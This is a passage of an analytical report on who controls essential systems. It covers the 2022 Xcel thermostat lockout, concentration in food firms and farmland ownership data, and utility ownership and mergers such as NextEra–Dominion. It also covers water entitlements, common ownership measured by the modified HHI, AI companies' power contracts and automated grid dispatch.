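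On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), Xcel locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house and found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. He said it was the first time in the thermostat programme's six years that customers had been unable to override the settings. Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the programme's total membership, so the lockout may have covered everyone enrolled. Those 22,000 are less than 2 per cent of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity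 customers in Colorado.

Romine stressed that customers had volunteered and agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Customers could choose whether to enrol, but that choice did not help those who had not understood the terms and later found themselves in a hot house.

Xcel locked customers out of the override when they had the most reason to use it and Xcel had the most reason to prevent them. One household using it would have made no noticeable difference, but if 22,000 households had each drawn an extra kilowatt, they would have added 22 megawatts to demand on a grid already short of power. Customers could therefore depend on the override only while the grid could handle the extra demand.

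The override share can measure how often customers use this power. If a company adjusts 1,000 thermostats ten times in a summer and customers override 500 of those adjustments, the share is 5 per cent. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator that it would track opt-outs and, if customers abused them, might change the terms of participation. Denver7's report gives no override share for earlier events, so it cannot show how often customers had used the override before they lost it.

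As with a grid supervisor, a low share would be hard to interpret anyway, because customers may be comfortable, out at work, unaware of the adjustment or worried about losing their reward. During the Colorado lockout, the share was zero because the controls did not work. To distinguish comfortable customers from locked-out ones, a tracker would also need to count failed attempts to override and the hours when the company had disabled the override.

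### When choice, exit and bargaining work

Clapp, Vriezen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corporate concentration and power matter for agency in food systems* that the dominance of a few large companies can weaken people's agency, meaning their ability to make choices and have a say. Dominant companies can raise prices and hold down what they pay farmers and workers. These companies' decisions also affect which technologies farmers can buy, what goes into packaged food and where supermarkets open. Large companies can also spend heavily on lobbying, and a few of them can act together more easily than many small ones.

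Some of their examples show how choice can fail. Canadian shoppers could easily change supermarkets, but four of the five major grocery firms secretly fixed bread prices between 2001 and 2015, so a shopper who switched might have moved to another member of the cartel. In the United States, supermarket chains that left poorer areas for the suburbs often made the next owner or tenant promise not to open a large supermarket on the old site. The remaining customers could refuse to shop at the local convenience store, but they might have nowhere else to buy food. Voters can face a similar problem when companies oppose a policy. Studies in several countries found that corporate lobbying helped weaken or stop taxes on sugary drinks.

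These cases show that the harm happens, but not how common it is. Clapp and colleagues chose them to illustrate their argument and acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed. One set of figures shows American grocers' profit margins rising from 1 per cent in 2019 to about 3 per cent in 2020 and 2021, then falling to 1.6 per cent by 2023, while other sources show flat or falling margins during the pandemic. Larger firms can also have lower costs, which may benefit customers. Clapp and colleagues still favour precautionary limits on corporate power, because a dominant firm can use its position whenever it wishes. The test of control supports them, because it is about what people could change, whether or not anyone has tried.

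The opposing view is that choice, the ability to leave and collective bargaining give participants real influence. The chicken industry makes part of this case when it says short contracts leave farmers free to switch. Clapp and colleagues themselves cite research finding that large firms sometimes benefit the farmers who contract with them, and that more competition among processors sometimes leaves small coffee and fruit farmers worse off. One possible reason is that processors are less willing to lend to farmers who may sell their crop to a rival. Those farmers would have more control over where they sell but less income, so a measure of control cannot be used as a measure of welfare.

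The option to leave a buyer or seller gives people influence over it when leaving is easy and the alternatives are independent of each other. A shopper in a town with several competing grocers has this influence. Most American cattle and hog producers have only two to four buyers, so leaving one helps only if another will pay more. A broiler grower with debts and only one processing plant within reach can hardly leave.

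Collective bargaining can work where exit fails. If 100 equal-sized farms supply one chicken plant and a single grower refuses new chicks, the plant loses 1 per cent of its birds. If all 100 refuse, the plant runs out of birds within about ten weeks, unless the company can bring them in from elsewhere. Together, the growers pass the first part of the test, which none of them could pass alone. The second part depends on whether their lenders will wait and whether the company can punish the organisers. Lawsuits are another way to act together. In 2024, Tyson and JBS agreed to pay about $140 million to settle claims that they had suppressed meatpacking workers' wages. The settlement compensated workers for past decisions but gave them no say in future ones. For growers who want a say, the rule against retaliation probably matters more than the payment rule, although the payment rule would do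 more for the lowest-ranked grower's income.

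## How concentrated is ownership of farmland and food companies?

Chicken growers often own their land and buildings, but the poultry company they contract with makes most of the decisions that determine their income. Landowners still have some powers, such as choosing a tenant, selling the land or leaving a field idle. It is hard to tell how concentrated those powers are, because most global figures are based on who farms the land rather than who owns it.

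### Who farms the land

The best-known estimate comes from *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?* (Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini, 2021). The paper found that the largest 1 per cent of farms, those above 50 hectares, operate more than 70 per cent of the world's farmland. Farms under two hectares make up 84 per cent of all farms but operate only about 12 per cent of the land.

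Lowder and her co-authors used published tables from agricultural censuses in 129 countries and territories because they could not get records of individual farms for so many places. The tables for 19 of these places lacked figures on area, so the researchers estimated it by multiplying the number of farms in each size band by the midpoint of the band. They scaled the estimates down if the total exceeded the country's farmland.

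According to *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), farms above 1,000 hectares are 0.1 per cent of all farms but operate 53.5 per cent of the farmland in 131 countries and territories. These roughly 290,000 farms cover the most land in Australia, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Argentina. To compare countries whose censuses use different size bands, FAO's researchers fitted a smooth curve to each country's census table and estimated how farm sizes vary within each band. The national data range in date from 2006 to 2023.

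These studies are weak evidence of a trend. A 2016 paper put the share of land on farms above 1,000 hectares at nearly 20 per cent, the 2021 paper at nearly 40 per cent, and FAO at 53.5 per cent. But Lowder and colleagues explain that the first increase came largely from adding Australia to the sample, and FAO then changed the method as well. Repeated censuses of the same countries are better evidence. Among 43 countries with a census in both the 2000 and 2020 rounds, average farm size rose in 26 and fell in 15, and most of the increases were in rich countries.

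Measured concentration also depends on whether landholders are ranked worldwide or within each country. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), by FAO, the International Land Coalition and the French research agency CIRAD, reports that the largest 10 per cent of landholders operate 89 per cent of farmland worldwide, but only 56 per cent in the average country. The worldwide figure is higher because it comes from a single ranking that includes both Australian cattle stations and Chinese vegetable plots, although their owners never compete for the same land. The country average is a better indicator of who has power over land within a country.

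Land area is also a poor guide to how much food farms produce. Farms larger than 1,000 hectares produce about 18 per cent of the dietary energy from crops in the 77 countries with data. That figure excludes livestock, and much of the land on the biggest farms is probably pasture.

None of these studies measures ownership. A census farm is a unit under single management, which FAO's definition counts "without regard to title, legal form, or size". If a farmer rents 50 hectares from each of twenty landlords, the census counts one farm of 1,000 hectares, although the land has twenty owners. It counts twenty farms if an investor buys them all and rents each to a different tenant. Farm sizes could therefore overstate or understate how concentrated ownership is in the United States, where many landlords do not farm.

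Some censuses also leave out companies and state farms, which can be the largest landholders. In the 2010 round, Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda surveyed only farms run by households. Cambodia counted both kinds and found that 101 farms run by companies or the government covered 20 per cent of the country's agricultural land, alongside nearly 1.9 million household farms.

### Who owns the land

Much of the world's land has no ownership record. FAO, ILC and CIRAD estimate that only 35 per cent of land is formally documented. In Mali, Niger and Guinea-Bissau, the top 10 per cent of landholders have all the documented land. A land registry there would show extreme concentration, partly because most farmers have no papers for the land they use.

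India has unusually detailed data on land ownership. A World Inequality Lab paper covers about 650 million people in 270,000 villages, according to Rediff's *Rural India's Land Inequality* (2026). The top 10 per cent of rural households own 44 per cent of the land, the top 1 per cent own 18 per cent, and 46 per cent of households own none.

Foreign owners of US agricultural land must report their holdings under the Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978, and the government publishes the figures each year. *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Agricultural Land Through December 31, 2024* (Estep, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that foreign investors held an interest in more than 46 million acres (about 19 million hectares), or 3.6 per cent of privately held agricultural land. Forest made up 47 per cent of that area and cropland 29 per cent. Foreign holdings have grown by an average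 of more than 2.4 million acres a year since 2017, four times as fast as in the previous five years.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has serious doubts about these data. Its report *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024) found that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) did not share timely data with the agencies that review foreign investments for security risks. Nemetz's *GAO Says USDA Tracking of Foreign Land Ownership 'Flawed'* lists other problems GAO found, including limited instructions for staff, data entry errors and no searchable database. USDA also relies largely on owners to report their own holdings. Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby group, notes that fines can reach 25 per cent of the land's value, but USDA's highest annual total is $1.2 million, in 2024.

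USDA has started to fix this. It launched an online reporting portal and asked the public in December 2025 how to modernise the reporting rules. It received eighteen comments and by February 2026 had set no date for a proposal, according to Skadden's *Update on Reporting Requirements for Foreign Agricultural Landholders* (2026). Year-to-year changes will still need care, because a correction can look like a sale. When owners report a past mistake, the department corrects it in the following year's figures and leaves the old spreadsheets unchanged, according to USDA's *Detailed Data Underlying the AFIDA Annual Reports*.

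Australia's register shows that foreign persons had interests in 50.3 million hectares of agricultural land at 30 June 2025, or 13.0 per cent of the total (Australian Taxation Office, *Agricultural land*, 2026). A company counts as foreign once foreigners own 20 per cent of it, so Australians can own most of a company on the register. The tax office estimates that Australian investors indirectly held 24.7 per cent of the registered land. Excluding their share reduces the foreign figure to 9.8 per cent of all agricultural land.

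About four-fifths of the registered interests are leases, which give a right to use the land for a period, not full title. Livestock occupies 87 per cent of the registered land and crops 7 per cent, so foreign interests in farmland are a poor guide to who grows Australia's wheat. Estimates of the foreign share of farmland will also become less reliable with time, because the statistics bureau has ended the farm census that supplied the total area, and the tax office still divides by the 2020–21 figure.

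Financial investors are harder to identify than foreign owners. According to the Land Matrix, a database of large land deals, foreign and major domestic investors have acquired 26.7 million hectares of agricultural land since 2000, about 0.9 per cent of the 2.9 billion hectares in FAO's farm data. FAO, ILC and CIRAD report that companies and financial firms now account for about 70 per cent of the large transactions tracked, and that pension funds make up 51 per cent of the entities in this group. The last two percentages are shares of deals and of buyers, and they exclude smaller purchases and land that investors already held, so they cannot show what fraction of the world's farmland financial investors own.

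Most of these investors hold shares in a company that owns the land, and they can sell the shares without selling the land. This can hide who controls it. In France, companies make up 42 per cent of farms and manage more than 67 per cent of farmland, but officials did not account for this until new laws in 2014 and 2021. Some of those companies surely belong to the families who farm the land, so the 67 per cent does not measure outside investment.

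### Landless households and hidden owners

Leaving out people who own nothing, or counting companies with the same owner as separate holders, can make ownership look more equal than it is.

Suppose a valley of 1,000 hectares has ten registered owners, five families and five companies, with 100 hectares each. The Gini coefficient among them is 0, and the HHI is 1,000. Ten more households in the valley have no land. If one investor owns all five companies, the valley really has six owners, one of whom holds half the land.

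| Who counts as a holder | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten registered owners | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ten registered owners and ten landless households | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Six true owners | 0.33 | 3,000 |
| Six true owners and ten landless households | 0.75 | 3,000 |

Adding the landless households changes only the Gini coefficient, while identifying the investor changes both measures. The two measures need to be reported together, with a note on who is counted.

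Including landless households raises the Gini coefficient for land ownership. If a fraction *p* of households has no land and the coefficient among the rest is *G*, the coefficient for all households is *p* + (1 − *p*)*G*. The average Indian village has a coefficient of 0.71 with landless households included. In a village with that coefficient and the national landless share of 46 per cent, the coefficient among landowners alone would be about 0.46. Landless households, which land registries do not list, would account for most of the measured inequality in such a village.

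The investor in the valley is a *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately profits from or directs an asset held through companies or trusts. American farmland reporting rules trace ownership through companies to some extent. A company can count as foreign if a single foreign person holds 10 per cent of it, or if unconnected foreigners together hold half, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But the law does not apply to American citizens, so an American who bought farmland through fifty companies would not appear in the foreign-holdings report. The report therefore cannot be used to measure how concentrated domestic ownership is.

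The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) attributes land held by a company or trust to the country of whoever appears to control it. When shares are widely held, it uses the location of the directors, the fund manager or the head office instead. The ATO warns that its country figures may therefore include places that investment funds use only as a base. The Bahamas and Monaco are both among the top ten source countries, with more than two million hectares between them. Outsiders cannot check who ultimately controls those holdings, because the ATO publishes only totals and the law keeps individual entries confidential.

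Even with a complete register, it would be hard to decide whether to count a pension fund's members or its managers as the owners of its farmland. The fund's thousands of members receive the profits, but its managers decide what to buy and who gets the lease. Ownership looks more concentrated if we count the managers. A tracker of control should count them, because they make the decisions, just as Berle and Means focused on the people running a company rather than its small shareholders.

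### Seeds, grain, meat and groceries

There are far fewer food companies than landowners, but their market shares are also uncertain. Clapp and colleagues point out that some of the largest are private companies that don't have to publish their sales, and that the total size of a market is often an estimate. Most of their figures give the combined share of the top few firms. This sets only a minimum for the HHI, because the index is lowest when the leading firms are equal in size. For example, four firms with a combined share of 85 per cent give an HHI of at least 4 × 21.25², or 1,806.

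| Market | Combined share of leading firms | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial seed, world (2021) | Four firms, 50–60% | 625–900 |
| Pesticides, world | Four firms, 70% | 1,225 |
| Maize seed, Brazil (2016) | Four firms, 97% | 2,352 |
| Grain trade, world | Five firms, 70–90% | 980–1,620 |
| Steers and heifers, US | Four firms, 85% | 1,806 |
| Hogs, US | Four firms, 67% | 1,122 |
| Grocery retail, Australia | Two firms, 67% | 2,245 |

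Three of these markets are above 1,800, the US threshold for high concentration, regardless of how the leading firms' combined share is split among them. The others could be above or below it. The estimates for the grain trade are too imprecise for a tracker to detect a merger between two of the smaller leading firms.

The seed and pesticide rows cover the same four companies. They emerged from a round of mergers after 2015, in which Dow merged with DuPont and spun off Corteva, Bayer bought Monsanto, and ChemChina bought Syngenta. BASF, the fourth, bought businesses that regulators forced the others to sell. A separate index for each market misses this overlap. A farmer who stops buying one firm's seed may still depend on that firm for weedkiller. But many small farmers in poorer countries get their seed outside commercial channels, so the four firms' share of all seed planted is smaller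 than their share of sales.

Researchers disagree about whether concentration has made seed more expensive. Several studies link concentration to higher prices in North America, but an OECD study using different methods found mixed results. Either way, prices may not show how much control a company has, since it can choose which varieties to develop and still sell them cheaply.

Measured concentration in grocery retail depends on the size of the area treated as the market. The four biggest American chains have about 40 per cent of national sales. The national HHI was only 593 in 2019, equivalent to about seventeen firms of equal size. The average was 1,881 for metropolitan areas and 3,737 for counties, and the county average is equivalent to fewer than three equal firms. The county figure is closer to what a shopper without a car faces, while the national figure is a better guide to a chain's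 bargaining power over a food manufacturer.

### Why five traders can matter more than 290,000 farms

The world's farmland is extremely unequal by the Gini coefficient but hardly concentrated by the HHI. If the 290,000 farms above 1,000 hectares were equal in size, they would add about 0.01 points to the global farmland HHI, compared with at least 980 for the five leading grain traders. A single farm of ten million hectares would add only about 0.1. The HHI for owners would be higher than the HHI for farms, because one owner can hold many farms, but only a very large hidden owner could raise it to the grain traders' level.

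The HHI is the better guide to whether any one holder can change the outcome for everyone else. Suppose 10,000 equal farms sell their wheat to five traders, who buy 16 per cent each, and several small ones, who buy the rest. A farm that holds back its harvest removes only 0.01 per cent of the wheat. If one of the five large traders stops buying, 16 per cent of the crop needs a new buyer, and the remaining traders have to handle 19 per cent more than usual to take it all. They may be willing to if they have empty silos and ships. If they don't, farmers with no storage must take whatever price they can get.

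A USDA study cited by Clapp and colleagues found a similar effect in the American cattle market, where meatpackers had been able to pay less since 2016 because they were few and their plants had limited spare capacity. The study supports including spare capacity in the measure, since a farmer has more choice among five traders with half-empty silos than among ten with full ones.

Traders also decide where food goes, and they can redirect a cargo while it is at sea, whereas landowners choose what to plant months before the harvest. In a shortage, importing countries depend on where traders send their cargoes, and some rely on very few companies. Three firms control 94 per cent of China's soy imports. A country that grows most of its own grain is less exposed to traders' decisions, and large landowners may matter more there.

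Landowners can also have more power locally than any trader. In an Indian village where nearly half the households have no land, a family that owns a third of the fields can decide who works this season, regardless of the world market. Global indices will not show this, so concentration needs to be measured by district for land and by the routes and ports served for traders.

Control of the grain trade could also pass to machines quickly, because so few companies dominate it. If the five leading companies let software choose their cargoes and destinations, automated decisions would direct most of the world's grain trade. Only five boards would have to agree, and the companies' market shares need not change. Fewer than ten companies have dominated the trade since the late 1800s, through the arrival of the telephone and the computer, so counting firms would not reveal the change either.

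## Who owns water and energy utilities?

Most households have only one supplier of piped water and one set of electricity wires, because a second network down the same street would rarely pay for itself. The HHI for delivery to any one house is therefore 10,000 almost everywhere, whether the owner is a town council, a cooperative or a foreign pension fund. For utilities, the kind of owner and who can replace the managers matter more than the HHI.

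### Customers by type of owner

The American Public Power Association (APPA), the trade body for publicly owned utilities, reports the latest federal survey data on electricity in its *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026). The data cover about 170 million customers in 2024, and one customer may be a whole household. The capacity shares below come from adding up APPA's megawatt figures.

| Type of owner | Number of utilities | Share of customers (%) | Share of generating capacity (%) |
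|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 174 | 66.2 | 34 |
| Publicly owned utilities | 1,998 | 15.0 | 10 |
| Cooperatives | 859 | 13.2 | 5 |
| Federal power agencies | 11 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| Generating companies that are not utilities | – | – | 46 |

According to APPA, investor-owned utilities are accountable to their shareholders, public utilities to their communities and cooperatives to their members. Customers of a public utility or a cooperative can therefore vote out the people in charge, at least indirectly. Customers of an investor-owned utility mostly depend on a state commission to restrain it. The average investor-owned utility has about 646,000 customers, fifty times as many as the average public one, so a dissatisfied group needs far more people to have influence.

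The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) put the 2017 investor-owned share at 72 per cent in *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019). The apparent six-point fall by 2024 is probably mostly due to a difference in counting. EIA sorted utilities into three types, while APPA's total also includes independent retailers and firms that own solar panels on customers' property. Excluding these two groups raises the 2024 share to 70 per cent.

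The company that owns the wires often doesn't own the power plants. Generating companies that are not utilities own about four-fifths of American wind and solar capacity. About 17.5 million customers of investor-owned utilities buy their electricity from another supplier and use the utility only for delivery.

A public owner may also hire a private company to run its grid. Two of the four public utilities with the most customers are the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority and the Long Island Power Authority, which together have about a tenth of all public power customers. LUMA Energy, a private company, began operating Puerto Rico's grid in 2021, and a subsidiary of the investor-owned group PSEG has run Long Island's since 2014. The ownership statistics list both utilities as public.

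Federal data on drinking water are older and cruder. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) counts 49,738 systems, which served 315.6 million people in 2021. Local governments and private owners each own nearly half. This count overstates the importance of private ownership, because 54 per cent of systems serve 500 people or fewer, and a homeowners' association counts as a private owner. The 9 per cent of systems that serve more than 10,000 people together supply 79 per cent of the population, and EPA's *Community Water System Survey* notes that most people are customers of large public systems.

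An older count by the University of North Carolina's Environmental Finance Center found that private systems served over 36 million people, or roughly one American in nine. EPA officials have started work on a new survey, but as of February 2026 they had no progress to report to GAO. Unlike the electricity figures, EPA's data include a category for systems that a public body owns and a private company operates. A tracker of control would need every register to distinguish owners from operators in this way.

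In England, by contrast, private companies have owned the pipes and treatment works since the government sold the regional water authorities of England and Wales in 1989. Severn Trent, United Utilities and Pennon, the parent of South West Water, are listed on the stock exchange. The Malaysian group YTL bought Wessex Water in 2002, and the Australian fund manager Macquarie took control of Southern Water in 2021. Households in Southampton and Chicago cannot choose their water supplier, but Chicagoans elect the mayor whose department supplies them, while English households have to rely on regulators and ministers.

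At Thames Water, the largest of these companies with about 16 million customers, even the shareholders lost much of their influence. The largest shareholder, the Canadian pension fund OMERS, wrote off its entire stake in 2024. In February 2025 the High Court approved an emergency loan of up to £3 billion from existing lenders. The lenders' terms then mattered more to the company's plans than the shareholders' votes, but a register of owners does not list lenders.

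### Mergers and buyouts

In 2026 NextEra Energy of Florida agreed to buy Dominion Energy of Virginia for about $67 billion in shares. The combined company would have about 10 million customers and 110 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *NextEra Acquires Dominion in $67B Deal, Forging World's Largest Utility Giant*. That is about 6 per cent of the United States' electricity customers and 8 per cent of its generating capacity.

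The merger would barely change measures of concentration. The national HHI for customers would rise by at most 17 points, and the HHI for any one household's wires would stay at 10,000. The local companies would keep their names, but one board and one chief executive would be in charge of them all.

Shareholders of NextEra and Dominion had approved the companies' merger by early September (Swagath, 2026, *NextEra-Dominion $66.8bn merger clears shareholder votes*). On 1 December the merger still needed several regulatory approvals, most critically in Virginia, according to S&P Global's *Understanding the NextEra-Dominion merger* (2026). Virginia's State Corporation Commission has until 11 January to decide. The commission's staff recommended rejection because the companies had not shown that customers would be adequately protected, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia regulators to hold hearing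 on proposed $67 billion Dominion-NextEra merger*.

The companies have already made concessions because the commission can veto the merger. The commission's staff and the state's consumer advocates proposed 117 conditions, and the companies accepted 101, asked for changes to 14 and disputed two. T&D World's *NextEra-Dominion Merger Hearings Could Influence Nationwide Re-Examination of Legacy Utility Rate Frameworks* reports that they did not agree to the six-year rate freeze that the governor wanted. Delay hurts the companies more than the commission, as in the Idaho water dispute. But unlike California and New York, Virginia does not explicitly require merging utilities to prove that customers will be better off, which limits what the commission can demand.

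Other recent deals have moved utilities and power plants into and out of private equity. In January 2026 Constellation Energy finished buying Calpine, a large owner of gas plants, from a group of sellers that included a private equity firm. In December 2025 the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners bought ALLETE, the parent of Minnesota Power, for $6.2 billion including debt. Minnesota's regulators approved that purchase against the advice of an administrative law judge. Blackstone's infrastructure arm agreed in May 2025 to pay $11.5 billion, including debt, for TXNM Energy, which supplies electricity in New Mexico and Texas. American Water and Essential Utilities, two of the largest listed American water companies, agreed to merge in October 2025.

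A buyout can replace thousands of shareholders, few of whom had much influence, with one or two who appoint the whole board. The customer statistics list the utility as investor-owned both before and after the buyout.

### Water rights without land or pipes

Owning a water utility means owning pipes and treatment works, but the right to the water can belong to someone else. In Australia, people can buy, sell and lease that right, called an entitlement, without owning any land. A farmer in the Murray-Darling Basin, the country's main irrigation region, could sell her entitlement and keep her fields, pump and connection to the irrigation channel. The land register would show no change, but she would have to buy water from other holders every season, and in a drought that water might cost more than her crop would earn.

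Foreign holders of Australian water entitlements must register them with the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). They had interests in 12.7 per cent of the country's entitlements at 30 June 2025, up from 12.3 per cent a year earlier, according to the ATO's *2024–25 report of foreign-owned Australian assets published* (2026). The ATO's *Water interests* (2025) gives the earlier total as 4,932 of 40,211 gigalitres. As with farmland, that total includes holdings by Australians through companies classed as foreign, which came to 755 gigalitres. Excluding them reduces the foreign share to 10.4 per cent.

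These holdings are more permanent than foreign interests in Australian farmland, which are mostly leases. Ongoing entitlements make up 87 per cent of the registered water. Foreign interests also vary by region, covering 28.1 per cent of surface water entitlements in the northern Murray-Darling Basin but only 7.8 per cent in the southern part. About two-thirds of the registered water is for agriculture. Mining accounts for 19 per cent, though some of that is water that mines pump out for safety, which may be too salty for any other use.

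The register is too slow to give early warning. A foreign company that acquired an entitlement in July 2025 had until 30 July 2026 to report it, under the rules described in McCullough Robertson's *Are your registrations watertight?* (2026). The ATO then takes months to publish the totals. It published those for June 2025 in March 2026, so a purchase made in July 2024 could take twenty months to appear. Leases likely to last five years or less don't count, so a foreign company could rent water on short contracts without ever appearing on the register.

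The ATO publishes no names, but Victoria names anyone with more than 2 per cent of the most reliable water rights in its largest northern river systems. In the Goulburn system, the Victorian Water Register (2025) lists the Commonwealth of Australia with 30.1 per cent, held mainly to keep water in the rivers for wildlife. State Street Australia had 3.5 per cent, Perpetual Corporate Trust 2.5 per cent and Coliban Water, a public utility, 2.1 per cent. Because every other holder has 2 per cent or less, the HHI must be between 929 and 1,053, and 906 of those points come from the Commonwealth. Its share was 29 per cent a year earlier, so its purchases added about 65 points, and it would be wrong to read that rise as a private takeover.

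Private holdings could still be more concentrated than they look. The Victorian Water Register combines holdings only if the owners' names match exactly, and it does not collect information about company structures. Some registered owners hold rights for other people, a service that State Street and Perpetual both offer. The register may therefore not show the investors who direct those rights.

### The same funds behind competing firms

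State Street, BlackRock and Vanguard are the three largest managers of index funds. These funds buy shares in every company on a list, which makes the three managers leading shareholders in most large American companies, including direct competitors. Economists call this common ownership. They worry that a company will compete less fiercely if its main shareholders also hold shares in its rivals.

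The ordinary HHI treats rivals as independent. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified version that allows for shared owners:

MHHI = HHI + the sum of *s*ⱼ × *s*ₖ × *w*ⱼₖ over every ordered pair of different firms

Here *s*ⱼ and *s*ₖ are the two firms' market shares, and *w*ⱼₖ is how much firm *j*'s managers value a dollar of firm *k*'s profit compared with a dollar of their own firm's. To calculate *w*ⱼₖ, the method multiplies each shareholder's influence over firm *j* by its stake in firm *k*, adds up the results, and divides by the same sum calculated with stakes in firm *j* instead.

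Suppose two generating companies, A and B, each sell half of a region's electricity, so the HHI is 5,000. One fund owns 20 per cent of each. One family owns 40 per cent of A, another owns 40 per cent of B, and the remaining shareholders are too small to have any influence. If influence is proportional to votes, A's managers value a dollar of A's profit at (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.20. They value a dollar of B's profit at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the fund is the only large shareholder in A that gains from it. B's profit therefore has 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2 times the weight of A's. B's managers give A's profit the same relative weight. Each company's weighting adds 50 × 50 × 0.2 = 500 points, so the modified HHI is 6,000.

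If both families sell their shares to small shareholders, the fund is the only influential owner left. The weight rises to 1 and the modified HHI to 10,000, the score for a monopoly, although the fund still owns only a fifth of each company. If the fund never uses its influence, the score is 5,000. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about control that researchers cannot confirm from share registers.

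The modified index suits generators that compete in a wholesale market. It is of little use for utilities with separate territories, which don't compete for the same households, but common ownership could still affect their mergers. In the merger of NextEra and Dominion, NextEra's shareholders would own 74.5 per cent of the combined company and Dominion's 25.5 per cent. A fund that owns 1 per cent of each would own 1 per cent of the combined company whatever the exchange terms, so it has little reason to care which side gets the better price.

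Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston measured control across the whole economy in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011). They traced the shareholders of 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database, then those shareholders' own shareholders, and so on up each chain. In one version of their method, anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls all of it, along with everything that company controls. The owner at the top of a pyramid like those Berle and Means described therefore counts as controlling all the revenue of the company at the bottom. The method also corrects for companies that own shares in one another, so that the same revenue isn't counted repeatedly.

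"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the combined revenue of transnational companies. A tightly linked core of 147 companies, mostly financial, held nearly 40 per cent. The data predate the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers, which is among the top fifty shareholders. The method measures the control that shareholders could have. It does not measure whether they use it, which is the main point of dispute about index funds.

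José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) linked common ownership to airline fares 3 to 7 per cent higher on the average American route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that ownership did not explain the higher fares. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) argue that index fund managers have good reason to do too little to improve companies and mostly defer to executives, because they pay for any such effort but keep only a tiny part of the gain as fees.

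The evidence is mixed on whether the big index fund managers control the energy companies they invest in. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board because the index fund managers, who had not proposed the change, voted for some of its candidates. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. The firms deny this, and in August 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

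In Fama and Jensen's terms, the index fund managers ratified the change at Exxon but did not initiate it. This gives them real power over who runs a company, but not over operating decisions such as when a power plant runs. At ALLETE, by contrast, BlackRock's infrastructure arm is one of two owners and can help choose the board. A tracker should therefore record a fund manager's index holdings separately from the companies it has bought outright, and report the modified HHI both with and without the assumption that index funds influence the companies they hold.

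### How much power AI companies own

AI and cloud companies have mostly bought electricity under long contracts, without buying the power plants. Four American nuclear deals are typical.

| Plant | Contract volume (MW) | Buyer and term | Owner and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) | 835 | Microsoft, 20 years | Constellation |
| Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | Meta, 20 years | Constellation |
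| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | up to 1,920 | Amazon, until 2042 | Talen, with a cooperative owning 10 per cent |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | up to 615 | Google, 25 years | NextEra |

Together these contracts cover about 4.5 gigawatts, or a third of one per cent of American generating capacity. The companies have contracts for far more wind and solar power. Crane and Duane Arnold had both closed before the deals, so part of the 4.5 gigawatts depends on reactors restarting.

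A contract gives the buyer fewer powers than ownership would. Microsoft cannot sell the Crane plant, appoint its managers or run its reactor. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, it has something like a withdrawal right, and nobody else can buy the same output while the contract lasts. Some contracts don't include a withdrawal right. Meta is paying for Clinton's emissions-free attributes, while the electricity continues to supply the local grid. Under many wind and solar contracts, the electricity also goes to the grid, and the buyer and generator only settle the difference between an agreed price and the market price. If the agreed price is $60 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $50, the buyer pays the generator $10. If the market price is $70, the generator pays the buyer $10.

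Regulators can also veto a contract's terms. In November 2024, federal energy regulators rejected a plan to send more of Susquehanna's output directly to an Amazon data centre next door. Talen and Amazon later agreed on a new deal that delivers the power through the grid.

Some AI companies are moving closer to owning and operating power plants. In December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion in cash plus assumed debt. The deal excluded Intersect's existing plants in Texas and California, so Alphabet was mainly buying projects still in development.

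xAI runs gas turbines, some of them rented, beside its data centre in Memphis. The local health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The company can decide when a rented turbine runs without owning it, so a register of plant owners would not show that control, or Microsoft's contract at Crane. Measuring how far AI companies control power supply requires separate totals for the megawatts they own, have under contract and operate.

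## How much of electricity dispatch do machines decide?

The owner of a power plant, or a buyer of all its output, rarely has sole control over how much it generates at a given time. On most large grids, a system operator can change the plant's output, and machines make or propose nearly all of the operator's decisions. How much people can decide depends on how quickly each decision must be made.

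### From milliseconds to a day ahead

| Decision | Typical time available | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line | About a tenth of a second | Protective relay | Choose the settings in advance |
| Correct small imbalances | Seconds | Automatic generation control | Set the rules and buy the capacity |
| Dispatch plants and batteries | About five minutes | Optimisation software | Adjust inputs, check results, issue their own instructions |
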